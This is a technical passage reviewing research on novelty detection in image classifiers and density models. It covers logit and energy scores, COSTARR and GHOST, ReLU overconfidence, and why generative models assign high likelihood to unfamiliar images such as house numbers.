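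In a second experiment, Dietterich and Guyer tested whether the missing features belong to the object or to its background. They used PASCAL VOC, a photo collection with an outline of each object. They trained a classifier on eight classes, including birds, boats and trains, and held out seven, including cats, cars and sofas. They then blurred the object in each familiar image and left the background sharp. If blurring changes a feature's activation, the feature must depend at least partly on the object.

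They called a feature a presence feature if blurring lowered its average activation for a class, and an absence feature if blurring raised it. Either kind can have a positive or negative weight, which gives four types. For each type, they measured how far the features' contributions to a novel image's top logit fell below their average for known images of the predicted class. The last column of the table shows the result for image 838, which had the lowest top logit of the 857 novel images.

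| Feature type | Effect of blurring on activation | Weight | Shortfall in image 838's top logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive presence | falls | positive | 6.232 |
| Negative absence | rises | negative | 1.114 |
| Negative presence | falls | negative | 0.130 |
| Positive absence | rises | positive | 0.050 |

Positive presence features account for about 83% of the total. A novel image could in principle score low because it strongly activates negative presence features, which count against the predicted class, as feathers count against "cat". The score would then be responding to something present in the image, but this effect accounts for almost none of the total.

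Image 838 is an extreme case, but the other 856 images support the same conclusion. Positive presence features produced nearly all the variation in score among the novel images. For the novel images with the highest top logits, where the detector was least accurate, these features contributed more than they did for an average known image. The detector's AUROC on this dataset was only 0.67, so the experiment is weaker evidence about what drives the scores of better detectors.

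### Two predictions and a complication

One of three predictions that Dietterich and Guyer derived from the hypothesis was that the maximum logit would beat the Mahalanobis score. The Mahalanobis score is a distance that weights features the same way for every class, whereas a logit mostly uses the features that matter for its own class. In five tests on CIFAR and ImageNet classes, AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.88 for the maximum logit and from 0.45 to 0.63 for the Mahalanobis score.

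The Mahalanobis score does better on textures, and its variants led in Rozumnyi and colleagues' tests, so the advantage of logits depends on the network and on the kind of novelty. The hypothesis can still hold, because it explains what logits measure and doesn't require them to be the best detector.

They also predicted that training on extra classes would help by giving the network more informative features. To test this, they chose ten known and ten novel classes from CIFAR-100, then trained one network on the known classes alone and another on the known classes plus the remaining 80. For both networks, the score was the largest of the ten known logits. Adding the extra classes raised AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886. *Empirical Evidences for the Effects of Feature Diversity in Open Set Recognition* (2025) likewise concludes that more diverse features can help detect novel classes.

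Better features may not fully explain the gain, though. Cross-entropy on 90 classes also trains the network to give the ten known classes low probabilities on images of the other 80. This works partly like training with outliers, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

### When familiar features mislead

The third prediction was that a detector would flag a familiar object if something covered it. In the invented example, a cat whose face is mostly hidden might activate the whisker feature at 1 instead of 4. Its logits would be 2, −1 and −1 and its energy about −2.1, close to the airplane's −1.7. Dietterich and Guyer tested this with their blurred PASCAL images, treating blur as an extreme form of occlusion. The AUROC for separating known from novel objects was 0.67 when both were sharp, and fell to 0.54, barely above chance, when they blurred the known ones.

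The opposite mistake is to accept a novel class as familiar because it shares features with a known one. An otter with visible whiskers could activate the whisker feature at 4 and get the same energy as the cat. To tell them apart, the network would need another feature with a suitable weight.

Real classifiers have the same problem. For one ImageNet class, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues compared 40 of its own images with the novel images that the network assigned to it most confidently. The top logit averaged 8.959 for the class's own images and 8.143 for the novel ones, too close for a reliable threshold. *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) reports a similar limitation for a score that measures how much the predictions change when the network's parameters change slightly. Known and novel inputs had overlapping scores when their classes resembled each other.

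A novel object can also go undetected when a familiar one is in the same picture. If the cat sits next to a model airplane, the whisker feature may still be at 4 and the feather feature at 1. The logits are 7, −5 and −2, and the energy is −7.0, much closer to the cat's −8.0 than to the airplane's −1.7. Dietterich and Guyer predicted this failure but didn't test it. They suggested first locating the objects in an image and then scoring each separately, which would help only if the object locator also finds objects of unknown kinds.

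An attacker can also alter an image to strengthen familiar features. Raising the maximum logit requires raising the logit of only one class, whereas lowering it requires lowering every logit that would otherwise be the largest. Dietterich and Guyer therefore expected that hiding a novel image from the detector would be very easy. Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2023), in *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks*, confirmed that scores are easier to raise than to lower.

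The effect on detection depends on which images the attacker changes. When Enevoldsen and colleagues raised the scores of novel images only, many of those images ranked above familiar ones. When they attacked every image the same way, familiar scores rose too, which preserved much of the ranking. Lowering every score hurt detection more, because familiar scores fell further than novel ones. The experiments used one dataset and one network, and the attacks required access to the network's parameters.

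### Far from the training data

Many novel images score low because they activate familiar features only weakly, but some inputs far from the training data activate features much more strongly than any training image does. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that in networks with ReLU hidden units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, softmax confidence approaches 1 as inputs move away from the origin in almost every direction.

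The proof scales an input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$, so that $\alpha x$ moves outward along a ray. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of convex regions. Within each region, the same hidden units are active, so every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Because the regions are convex, a ray that leaves one can't return to it. The ray therefore eventually stays in a single region, where each logit has the form $a_k + s_k\alpha$, with a fixed slope $s_k$. The logit with the largest slope rises further and further above the others, so its softmax probability approaches 1. The only condition is that no two logits have identical linear parts in a region, which is true of almost any trained network.

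The theorem is about softmax probabilities, so energy needs one more step. Far along the ray, minus the energy is almost equal to the largest logit. If that logit has a positive slope, energy falls without limit. For example, suppose the two logits are $2 + 0.5\alpha$ and $1 - 0.5\alpha$:

| $\alpha$ | Logits | Energy | Top probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 and 0.5 | −2.6 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 7 and −4 | −7.0 | 0.99998 |
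| 100 | 52 and −49 | −52.0 | almost exactly 1 |

At $\alpha = 100$, the energy is far below the −11.19 of the CIFAR-10 image in the previous section, so a detector would rank this input as extremely familiar.

The two scores can also disagree. If the logits are $2 - 0.5\alpha$ and $1 - \alpha$, then at $\alpha = 100$ they are −48 and −99. The top probability is again almost 1, but the energy is +48, so the energy detector correctly flags the input.

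This second case is unlikely in a network trained with weight decay. If each feature's weights add up to zero across the classes, the logits add up to the same constant for every input. Their slopes along the ray then add up to zero, so at least one slope is positive unless all are zero. The energy of such a network therefore falls without limit in almost every direction where Hein and colleagues' theorem applies. In real networks, the weights add up to zero only approximately, so exceptions are possible.

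*Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (Elflein, 2023) proposes an energy-based classifier that in theory behaves better far from the data. One simple way to get such behaviour is to make all the last layer's weights negative. ReLU features are never negative, so larger activations could then only lower the logits and raise the energy.

To check how far an input has to move in practice, Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until the classifier was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for house numbers. Most of the scaled inputs were no longer valid images because their pixel values exceeded the allowed maximum. But when the researchers brought the inputs back into the valid range, the classifiers were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of them. The researchers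 measured only softmax confidence, so the experiment doesn't show how low the energies were.

Training on noise helped when pixel values stayed within the valid range. Hein and colleagues trained classifiers to give equal probabilities to all classes on noise images, including noise altered slightly to raise confidence. The share of confident predictions on the same test fell to zero for digits and CIFAR-100 and to 3.4% for CIFAR-10, though it was still 50.2% for house numbers. Without the limit on pixel values, some scaling factor still produced high confidence every time, as the theorem implies. For CIFAR-100, the median scaling factor did not change.

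The underlying problem is that a logit has no penalty for too much of a familiar feature. ReAct's cap on large activations is one partial remedy. Another is to use a network whose units respond less as an input moves away from stored examples, such as a radial basis function network. Hein and colleagues show that this network's class probabilities become nearly equal far from the data. All its logits approach zero, so its energy approaches $-\log K$, where $K$ is the number of classes, instead of falling without limit.

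### Recovering what the logits discard

A better score could help if the features contain evidence of novelty that the logits don't use. In *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, Garrepalli (2022) tested for such evidence by training a second classifier to separate known from novel images, using only the first network's features. This "oracle" learned from examples of the same novel classes it was tested on, so it isn't a usable detector, but it gives an idea of how much information about novelty the features hold.

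On CIFAR-100, with 80 known and 20 novel classes, the maximum logit had an AUROC of 0.717 and the oracle 0.803. On CIFAR-10, with six known and four novel classes, the AUROCs were 0.776 and 0.905. When Garrepalli also trained the features on the novel classes, the oracle's AUROC rose only slightly on CIFAR-100, to 0.822, but reached 0.987 on CIFAR-10. A better score could therefore close much of the gap on these datasets, but on CIFAR-10 the features also lacked useful information.

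The COSTARR paper proposes the attenuation hypothesis to explain the unused information. A feature that is useful for one class often has a weight near zero for another, because it should not affect the second class's logit. When the network assigns a novel image to the second class, an unusual activation of that feature therefore barely changes the logit. For instance, if "cat" had a weight near zero for a wheel feature, strong wheel activation would hardly affect the cat logit, even though cats don't have wheels.

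The resulting detector, COSTARR, starts from the class with the highest logit. It multiplies each feature by that class's weight for it, then appends these products to the raw features to form one vector. It measures the cosine similarity between this vector and the average vector for the class's training images, and multiplies that similarity by the top logit, rescaled to between 0 and 1. For the ImageNet class whose average logits were 8.959 for known images and 8.143 for novel ones, the average COSTARR scores were 0.647 and 0.369, a much clearer separation.

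Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues also measured each method's accuracy at a threshold set in advance on other known and novel images. The test used ImageNet images as familiar inputs and NINCO images as novel ones. With a ResNet-50, COSTARR reached 0.693, compared with 0.675 for the softmax score and 0.641 for the maximum logit. With Hiera-H, a large transformer, COSTARR reached 0.788, compared with 0.744 for the softmax score and 0.723 for the maximum logit.

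These gains don't all support the attenuation hypothesis. The paper also reports tests with parts of the method removed, using a measure that combines correct classification of known images with rejection of novel ones. On Hiera-H with NINCO, the maximum logit scored 0.706 and the full method 0.812. A version that used only the weighted features, where attenuation has already happened, scored 0.807, so nearly all the improvement on that network came from comparing activations with the class's usual pattern. Restoring the raw features added little. On the ResNet-50, however, the weighted features alone scored 0.365 and the raw features alone 0.681, close to the full method's 0.699. Raw features clearly matter for some networks, but there is weaker support for the claim that a detector needs both raw and weighted features.

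A second detector from much the same group, described by Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *GHOST*, also compares activations with the predicted class's usual pattern. For each class $k$ and feature $j$, it stores the mean $\mu_{kj}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{kj}$ over correctly classified training images. It then divides the top logit by the total deviation from those means:

$$\gamma = \frac{f_k}{\sum_j |z_j - \mu_{kj}|/\sigma_{kj}}$$

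Here $k$ is the predicted class. An image can have a high logit and still get a low $\gamma$ if its features are unusual for that class. In one case, the network misclassified a novel shark as a hammerhead, but the shark's features deviated from the hammerhead averages much more than a real hammerhead's did.

On a large transformer trained on ImageNet, GHOST had an AUROC of 0.91 on NINCO, compared with 0.83 for the softmax score and 0.79 for the maximum logit. It accepted 47% of the novel images at the FPR95 threshold, while the other two accepted 65% and 62%. In a separate test on samples from the same data, GHOST's average AUROC was 0.90, compared with 0.74 for energy. GHOST did worse on DenseNet-121, an older convolutional network. About 8% of that network's feature distributions failed a test for being Gaussian, compared with about 3% for the transformer. DenseNet-121 was also the least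 accurate of the four classifiers tested, which may be another reason.

Both methods also keep the score from growing without limit far from the data. Along a ray, GHOST's numerator and denominator both eventually grow in proportion to $\alpha$, so $\gamma$ approaches a finite value. COSTARR's score is bounded because it caps the rescaled logit at 1 and uses cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the vector. A bounded score can still stay above the threshold, so neither method is guaranteed to raise an alarm.

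COSTARR and GHOST come closer to detecting novelty than a logit does, because they can respond to an unexpected feature as well as a missing one, but only if the network already computes that feature. If a novel object beside a cat activates no learned feature and leaves the cat's activations unchanged, both scores stay the same. Dietterich and Guyer compare this limit to a 1970 experiment in which kittens raised seeing only vertical lines were later almost blind to horizontal ones, and vice versa. As a possible way around it, they suggest training a separate detector for anything in an image that looks like interesting content, whatever its class. If this detector picks out a region that activates few learned features, the region might contain a novel object.

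## Density models and the novel inputs they accept

In 2018, researchers found that generative models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave a higher density $p(x)$ to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs, even though an image unlike any in the training data should have a low density. In 1994, Christopher Bishop had proposed screening a neural network's inputs by density. Density seems a more natural familiarity score than one based on a classifier's features, because a generative model has to fit every detail of the training images, while a classifier only has to learn what separates its classes.

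### Learning a density

Most density models learn by maximum likelihood, which adjusts the parameters to maximize the average log density of the training images. A density has to integrate to one, so raising it on the training images lowers it somewhere else. The objective has no term for the density of any particular novel image.

An autoregressive model, such as PixelCNN, puts the $D$ pixel values of an image in a fixed order and predicts each one from those before it. The density is the product of the predictions:

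$$p(x) = p(x_1)\,p(x_2 \mid x_1)\cdots p(x_D \mid x_1,\dots,x_{D-1})$$

Each factor is a distribution over a single pixel value, which a network can easily normalise, so the product needs no further correction.

A normalizing flow instead learns an invertible function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a vector $z = f(x)$ of the same size. The training makes these vectors follow a simple density $p_z$, usually a standard Gaussian. The log density of an image is then

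$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The second term corrects for how much $f$ stretches the space around $x$. Suppose $f(x) = 2x$ in one dimension. The point $x = 0.5$ goes to $z = 1$, where the standard Gaussian has a density of 0.242. $f$ doubles every length, so the same probability fits into half the width on the $x$ axis, and the density at $x$ is $2 \times 0.242 = 0.484$.

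For images, $f$ must be easy to invert and its Jacobian determinant easy to compute. Glow, a widely used flow, meets both requirements with coupling layers. Each layer copies half of its input unchanged and feeds that half to a network, which outputs a scale and a shift for the other half. To invert the layer, the model recomputes the scale and shift from the copied half and uses them to recover the other half. The layer's log determinant is the sum of the logarithms of the scales.

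An energy-based model avoids both restrictions. Any network that outputs a single number can serve as $E(x)$, but then nobody can compute the partition function $Z$. Training uses the gradient of the log density, which needs only samples:

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x) = -\nabla_\theta E_\theta(x) + \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta E_\theta(x')\big]$$

Following this gradient lowers the energy of the training image $x$ and raises the energy of images $x'$ drawn from the model itself. If the model assigns low energy to images that don't occur in the data, sampling should eventually find them, and the second term will raise their energy.

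Du, Li and colleagues (2021) describe how this works in practice in *Improved Contrastive Divergence Training of Energy-Based Model*. Sampling starts from stored samples of earlier rounds or, 1% of the time, from random noise. Each sample moves toward lower energy in small steps, with a little noise added at each step. This method, contrastive divergence, limits the number of steps because reaching the model's true distribution could take exponentially long. The usual version also leaves out the part of the gradient that accounts for how changing the energy changes where the samples end up. Du and colleagues found that training often became unstable without this part, so they restored it with an extra loss that favours samples that have low energy and differ from one another. They also altered the stored samples between rounds, for instance by flipping or blurring them, to help the sampling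 reach more kinds of image.

Grathwohl and colleagues' joint energy model (JEM) applies the same procedure to the energy computed from a classifier's logits while also training on the labels, so the energy is no longer arbitrary.

None of these energies includes $\log Z$, but this doesn't affect detection because $\log Z$ is the same for every input. It matters only when comparing densities from two different models.

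### House numbers under a model of animals and vehicles

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and on FashionMNIST, which contains greyscale images of clothing. They measured log density in bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of pixel values, so fewer bits mean a higher density.

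| Training set | Held-out images from the same set | Novel images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a gap of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits. The whole distribution of house-number scores lay higher, so a few odd images didn't cause the gap. The novel images also scored higher under PixelCNN and under a variational autoencoder, a model that only approximates its density. The gap was present throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped, and averaging five separately trained models gave nearly the same result. Images of a single colour got the highest densities of all, at 0.589 bits per value. The effect is one-sided, since a Glow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images higher densities than house numbers.

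The stretching term in the flow's formula was much higher for house numbers, but it doesn't fully explain their higher scores. Nalisnick and colleagues built a version of Glow in which this term is the same for every image, and house numbers still scored higher. They derived an approximate explanation for this version. The two datasets have roughly the same average image, but house numbers vary less around it. A model whose log density curves downward from a central point gives higher scores to images closer to that point.

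A standard Gaussian gives the simplest case. The average log density of data with mean zero and variance $v$ is a constant minus $v/2$ per dimension. Data with a variance of 0.5 therefore scores 0.25 higher per dimension than data that actually came from the Gaussian. For the constant-volume Glow, the same calculation over the three colour channels gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{SVHN}}[\log p] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{CIFAR}}[\log p] \approx \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\big(12.3\,\alpha_1^2 + 6.5\,\alpha_2^2 + 14.5\,\alpha_3^2\big)$$

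The numerical coefficients are the differences in variance between the datasets, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of $p_z$, and the $\alpha$s depend on the network's weights. The $\alpha$s are squared, so they can't make a term negative, and the approximation predicts the failure for almost any weights. It also predicts that moving pixel values toward mid-grey should raise an image's density, which Nalisnick and colleagues confirmed. The calculation is a crude second-order approximation around the average image, and it doesn't cover the ordinary Glow.

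### Do energy-based models avoid the problem?

Du and colleagues compared several density models trained on CIFAR-10. IGEBM is an earlier energy-based model, and the last column shows their own model. The interpolations are blends of CIFAR-10 images.

| Novel images | PixelCNN++ | Glow | IGEBM | JEM | Du and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
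| Textures | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Interpolations | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

All these figures are AUROCs, where 0.5 is chance, so Glow and PixelCNN++ did worse than chance on house numbers and textures. The new model did far better on both, but it scored 0.65 on interpolations, below PixelCNN++'s 0.71. JEM's figures aren't directly comparable because it trains on labels. Du and colleagues suggest that better sampling removed regions that had wrongly been given low energy.

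A broader comparison found a much smaller advantage. In *On Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*, Elflein, Charpentier and colleagues (2021) trained energy-based models in three ways on two image datasets and two tables of measurements. They reported average precision, which is calculated by finding, for each familiar input, what share of the inputs scoring at least as high are familiar, and then averaging those shares. On average, models trained by contrastive divergence scored 11.9% better than flows, and models that used a second network to supply the samples scored 4.3% better. Models trained by score matching, which fits the gradient of the log density without sampling, scored 4.3% worse. On house numbers, contrastive divergence reached 61%, with a spread of about 25 points, while the flow reached 32%.

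Elflein and colleagues then tested what might explain the gains:

- **Fewer dimensions.** A flow must keep every dimension of the image because it is invertible, while an energy function can discard some. All three kinds of energy-based model have this freedom, yet they didn't consistently beat flows, so it can't explain much.
- **Labels.** Adding a classification loss, as JEM does, improved average precision on natural novel inputs by 29.6% overall. Nearly all of that came from clothing pictures and tables. On CIFAR-10 the changes were −10.8%, +7.3% and −1.2% for the three training methods. Labels also made noise, single-colour images and wrongly scaled inputs harder to detect, by 11.7% on average.
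- **Bottlenecks.** Forcing the network to compress its features to a fifth of their size after every block improved detection of natural images for all three methods, by 15% to 20% on CIFAR-10.

In another test, energy-based models trained without labels gave higher densities to smoother patterns of noise, but a model trained with labels did not. So energy-based models can share flows' bias toward simple images. Elflein and colleagues chose among their models using novel images from some of the same datasets that they later tested on, which weakens the comparison.

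### Simple images and likelihood ratios

In *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) centre their explanation on smoothness. They took images of random noise, averaged the pixels over larger and larger blocks, and scored the results with a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. The density rose at every step, from pure noise to a single flat colour.

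They then measured the complexity of real images by how many bits a lossless compressor, such as PNG, needs to store them. Across twelve datasets, the correlation between compressed size and log density was between −0.90 and −0.96 for models trained on CIFAR-10, and about −0.77 for models trained on clothing. Compressed size by itself was nearly as bad a detector of house numbers as Glow's density, with an AUROC of 0.077 compared with 0.083. (Du and colleagues' 0.24 for Glow is higher, so the exact figure depends on the setup, but both are far below chance.)

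The correlation makes sense, because $-\log_2 p(x)$ is itself the length of an ideal code for the image under the model. An image with large flat areas needs few bits under almost any reasonable code, including one built for photographs of animals. Serrà and colleagues therefore subtract the part that any compressor could achieve:

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x)$$

Here $L(x)$ is the compressed size, both terms are in bits per dimension, and a higher $S$ means less familiar. Suppose the model needs 2.4 bits per dimension for a house number and a compressor needs 2.0, while a photo of a frog takes 3.5 and 4.5. The model alone ranks the house number as more familiar. After the subtraction, the house number gets 0.4 and the frog −1.0, so the order is right. (The figures are invented.)

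With Glow and the FLIF compressor, the correction raised the AUROC on house numbers from 0.083 to 0.950, and on celebrity faces from 0.621 to 0.863. It helped less where the novel images were about as complex as the familiar ones. On CIFAR-100, it raised the AUROC from 0.582 to 0.736 with Glow and from 0.526 to 0.535 with PixelCNN++. The 0.736 slightly overstates how well the score detects novel images, because Serrà and colleagues used training images as the familiar set, and Glow's corrected score also separated held-out CIFAR-10 images from training images, with an AUROC of 0.618. The choice of compressor can also matter a lot. For a Glow trained on clothing, the AUROC on handwritten digits was 0.997 with FLIF and 0.493 with JPEG2000.

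The corrected score is a likelihood ratio. A compressor implicitly assigns each image the probability $2^{-L}$, where $L$ is the code length, counted here in total bits, so subtracting the two code lengths compares the trained model with a general-purpose one. Other versions replace the compressor with a second generative model. In 2019, Ren and colleagues trained this second model on randomly altered copies of the training images, which keep the background statistics but lose much of the content. If both models describe backgrounds equally well, the background's contribution cancels and the ratio reflects the content. Serrà and colleagues list this method's AUROC on house numbers as 0.912.

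Like a fine-tuned energy, a likelihood ratio is the best possible score only if the second model matches the novel inputs the detector encounters. Bitterwolf and colleagues also trained binary classifiers to separate the same two sources. The classifiers performed about as well as the ratios, and both did poorly compared with methods that use class labels.

### Typical sets

According to the second explanation, house numbers might have a high density, but that would not make them familiar. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) point out that samples from a high-dimensional distribution almost never come from where the density is highest.

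A standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, has its highest density at the centre, which can stand for a plain grey picture. The squared distance of a sample from the centre is the sum of 3,072 squared values, each averaging 1, so the distance is close to $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55.4$. Its standard deviation is only about 0.7, so practically every sample lies between 52 and 59 from the centre. The log density is $3072/2 = 1536$ higher at the centre than at the typical distance, which makes the centre about $10^{667}$ times denser. Samples still almost never land near the centre, because the region there has so little volume.

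The shell is an example of a typical set, the set of inputs whose log density is close to the distribution's average. Nalisnick and colleagues turn this into a test for a batch of $M$ inputs:

$$\hat\epsilon = \left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - H\right|$$

$H$ is the average of $-\log p$ over the training images. The test flags the batch if $\hat\epsilon$ exceeds a threshold set by resampling batches of held-out images. Unlike a plain density score, it flags a batch when the density is too high as well as too low.

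The evidence for the test is mixed. Nalisnick and colleagues report that it caught several of the problem cases from 2018, but that results for the same pair of datasets varied drastically between generative models. Serrà and colleagues list a score of 0.420 for the test on house numbers with batches of two. This may be the share of batches flagged rather than an AUROC, because the original test gave a yes-or-no answer at a fixed confidence level. When Serrà and colleagues applied the same two-sided idea to single images, using their own Glow model, the AUROC on house numbers was 0.845. On celebrity faces, whose densities lay closer to the CIFAR-10 average, it fell from 0.621 to 0.458. A larger batch makes the average more precise, but only if everything in it comes from the same source.

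*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) argues that there is no particular reason to define familiar inputs as those in the typical set. If 100 coins each land heads three times in four, a typical result has about 75 heads. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, which is roughly 850 billion times more probable than any particular sequence with 75, yet the typical set excludes it. Replacing one 75-head sequence in the set with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size that is slightly more probable. If a set defines what is familiar because it is small and has nearly all the probability, this new set qualifies too, even though it includes the all-heads sequence and excludes an ordinary one.

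### Errors in the model

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to errors in the model's density estimate. The CIFAR-10 distribution covers images of animals and vehicles, and we would not expect to get a house number from it however many samples we drew. If so, the true density of house numbers is zero, and a model that assigns them a high density is wrong.

A model can produce good images, never generate house numbers, and still score house numbers above familiar images, because the error can be tiny overall. Zhang and colleagues show this with a small calculation. Suppose there are a million possible familiar images, all equally likely, and 10,000 possible novel ones that never occur. A perfect model gives each familiar image a probability of $10^{-6}$. If 1% of the total probability is instead spread evenly over the novel images, each of them gets $0.01/10{,}000 = 10^{-6}$, while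 each familiar image drops to $0.99 \times 10^{-6}$. Every novel image now outscores every familiar one, so the AUROC is zero. Yet 99% of the model's samples are still familiar images, and the average log probability of familiar images has fallen only from −13.816 to −13.826. With 100 novel images instead of 10,000, moving 0.01% of the probability has the same effect on the ranking.

The example depends on the novel images occupying a much smaller volume than the familiar ones. Zhang and colleagues consider this plausible for house numbers and digits, because far fewer combinations of pixels make a smooth picture than a textured one. This also reconciles their account with the complexity results, since model error can be why some novel images wrongly get a high density, while compressed size predicts which images those are.

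Zhang and colleagues' best evidence comes from retraining a PixelCNN++ with an added penalty on the density of novel images. It fitted the familiar images as well as before, so the same architecture can represent a model without the failure, but ordinary training doesn't find it. The penalty isn't a general remedy because it needs examples of the novel images. A better generative model is also not always a better detector. In a study they cite, replacing Glow's convolutional layers with fully connected ones improved detection but worsened the fit to familiar images.

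On this view, the typicality test works for a different reason from the one its inventors gave. If a model mistakenly assigns very high densities to some novel images, then flagging unusually high densities catches those errors, whether or not typical sets explain them.

### Why every score has blind spots

Even a perfect density model would not detect every novel distribution. Zhang and colleagues prove that for almost any score computed from a single input, there is another distribution that the score detects no better than chance.

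The proof uses the fact that a score reduces an input to one number, so many different inputs share the same value. Moving probability among inputs with equal scores turns the training distribution into a different one whose scores have exactly the same distribution. If novel inputs come from this new distribution, the detector flags the same share of them as of familiar inputs at every threshold, so the AUROC is 0.5. The only condition is that knowing the score doesn't determine the input.

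For example, the density of a two-dimensional standard Gaussian depends only on distance from the centre. Rotating each sampled point around the centre onto a single diagonal line makes a change that is obvious in a plot but leaves every point's density the same. A density score therefore can't distinguish the two distributions. The typicality test can't either, because it uses only the log density.

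This means nobody can guarantee in advance that a given score will work, but it may still work on the inputs a system actually receives.

### The same data in other coordinates

*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) raises a different problem, which remains even if the model makes no errors. Density is probability per unit of volume, and volume depends on the coordinates used to record the data.

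Suppose $x$ follows a standard Gaussian. Its cumulative distribution function $\Phi(x)$ is the probability of getting a value below $x$. Record $u = \Phi(x)$ instead of $x$. The function is invertible, so $u$ contains exactly the same information. Its slope at $x$ is the Gaussian density $\varphi(x)$, so the change-of-variables formula gives

$$p_u(u) = \frac{\varphi(x)}{\Phi'(x)} = \frac{\varphi(x)}{\varphi(x)} = 1$$

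| $x$ | Density of $x$ | $u = \Phi(x)$ | Density of $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.977 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.00013 | 0.99997 | 1 |

In the first coordinates, the point 4 looks like an outlier because its density is about 3,000 times lower than at the centre. In the second, all points have the same density, so neither a density score nor a typicality test can tell them apart.

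A similar construction works in any number of dimensions. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of coordinates can produce almost any ranking, including the reverse of the original. A change of coordinates can even swap the densities of one inlier and one outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Linear changes, such as halving every pixel value, preserve the ranking because they multiply all densities by the same constant, but cameras and image formats routinely apply nonlinear changes. Typical sets also depend on the coordinates. If we describe the 3,072-dimensional Gaussian by distance and direction from the centre instead of by pixel values, the density peaks at the shell rather than at the centre.

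Zhang and colleagues reply that no change of coordinates can move an impossible input into the set of possible ones. If house numbers have a true density of zero, their density is still zero after the change. Le Lan and Dinh answer that adding even slight Gaussian noise to the data makes the density positive everywhere, so they doubt that distributions of real images are fully separate. They and Zhang's group disagree about an assumption that nobody can test with a finite dataset. In practice, the zero-density case helps little, because deep density models give every image a positive density.

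Likelihood ratios don't depend on the choice of coordinates, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor at each point and the factor cancels. They depend instead on the choice of the second distribution, which is at least explicit.

A plain density score also makes such a choice, without stating it. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that ranking images by density is the same as ranking them with an ideal classifier that separates the training data from uniform noise. Uniform noise has a density of 1 at every point of the unit cube, so the classifier's probability that $x$ is a training image is

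$$\frac{p(x)}{p(x) + \lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the ratio of noise images to training images. This rises steadily with $p(x)$, so the two rankings are identical. Uniform noise looks like television static. A classifier that learned only to separate photographs of animals from static would have no reason to reject a house number, which is even less like static than most photographs are. The coordinates matter for the same reason, because noise that is uniform in one set of coordinates isn't uniform in another.

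The equivalence holds for perfect models. Du and colleagues train their model with contrastive divergence, which has the same ideal solution as maximum likelihood. If their model detects house numbers better than Glow does, the difference must therefore come from the errors each model makes in approximating that solution. One plausible reason is that contrastive divergence trains the model against its own samples, which are much closer to real images than static is.

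These arguments also apply to diffusion models, now a standard way to generate images. Diffusion models learn to remove noise from an image in small steps, an objective that Du and colleagues class with score matching. Running those steps in reverse without added randomness turns an image into noise along a fixed, reversible path, and adding up the stretching along the path gives a log density by the same rule as for a flow. If that density were exact, it would rank images in the same order as an exact flow. A diffusion likelihood can therefore do better or worse than Glow's only because of its errors, and it changes in the same way when the coordinates change.

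### Densities of features

If pixel values are poor coordinates for judging novelty, one remedy is to estimate a density over a classifier's features instead. The Mahalanobis score is the simplest version. It treats the features of each class $k$ as a Gaussian with its own mean $\mu_k$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that all classes share. For an image with features $z$, it computes

$$M(x) = \min_k\,(z - \mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu_k)$$

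The log density of $z$ under class $k$'s Gaussian is a constant minus half the corresponding distance, so a low $M$ means a high density under the nearest class. Dividing by the covariance makes the score sensitive to features that vary little. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.1. A deviation of 1 in the first feature adds $1/4$ to the score, and the same deviation in the second adds 100. An unusual value of a feature can therefore raise the score even if that feature has no effect on the predicted class's logit.

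Serrà and colleagues list an AUROC of 0.991 on house numbers for the Mahalanobis score with a CIFAR-10 classifier, which is higher than the results for both their own score and Ren and colleagues' likelihood ratio. The comparison isn't quite equal, since the Mahalanobis score benefits from class labels. The Mahalanobis score is also less dependable than this figure suggests, since it did poorly on species photographs in the 2026 ImageNet tests.

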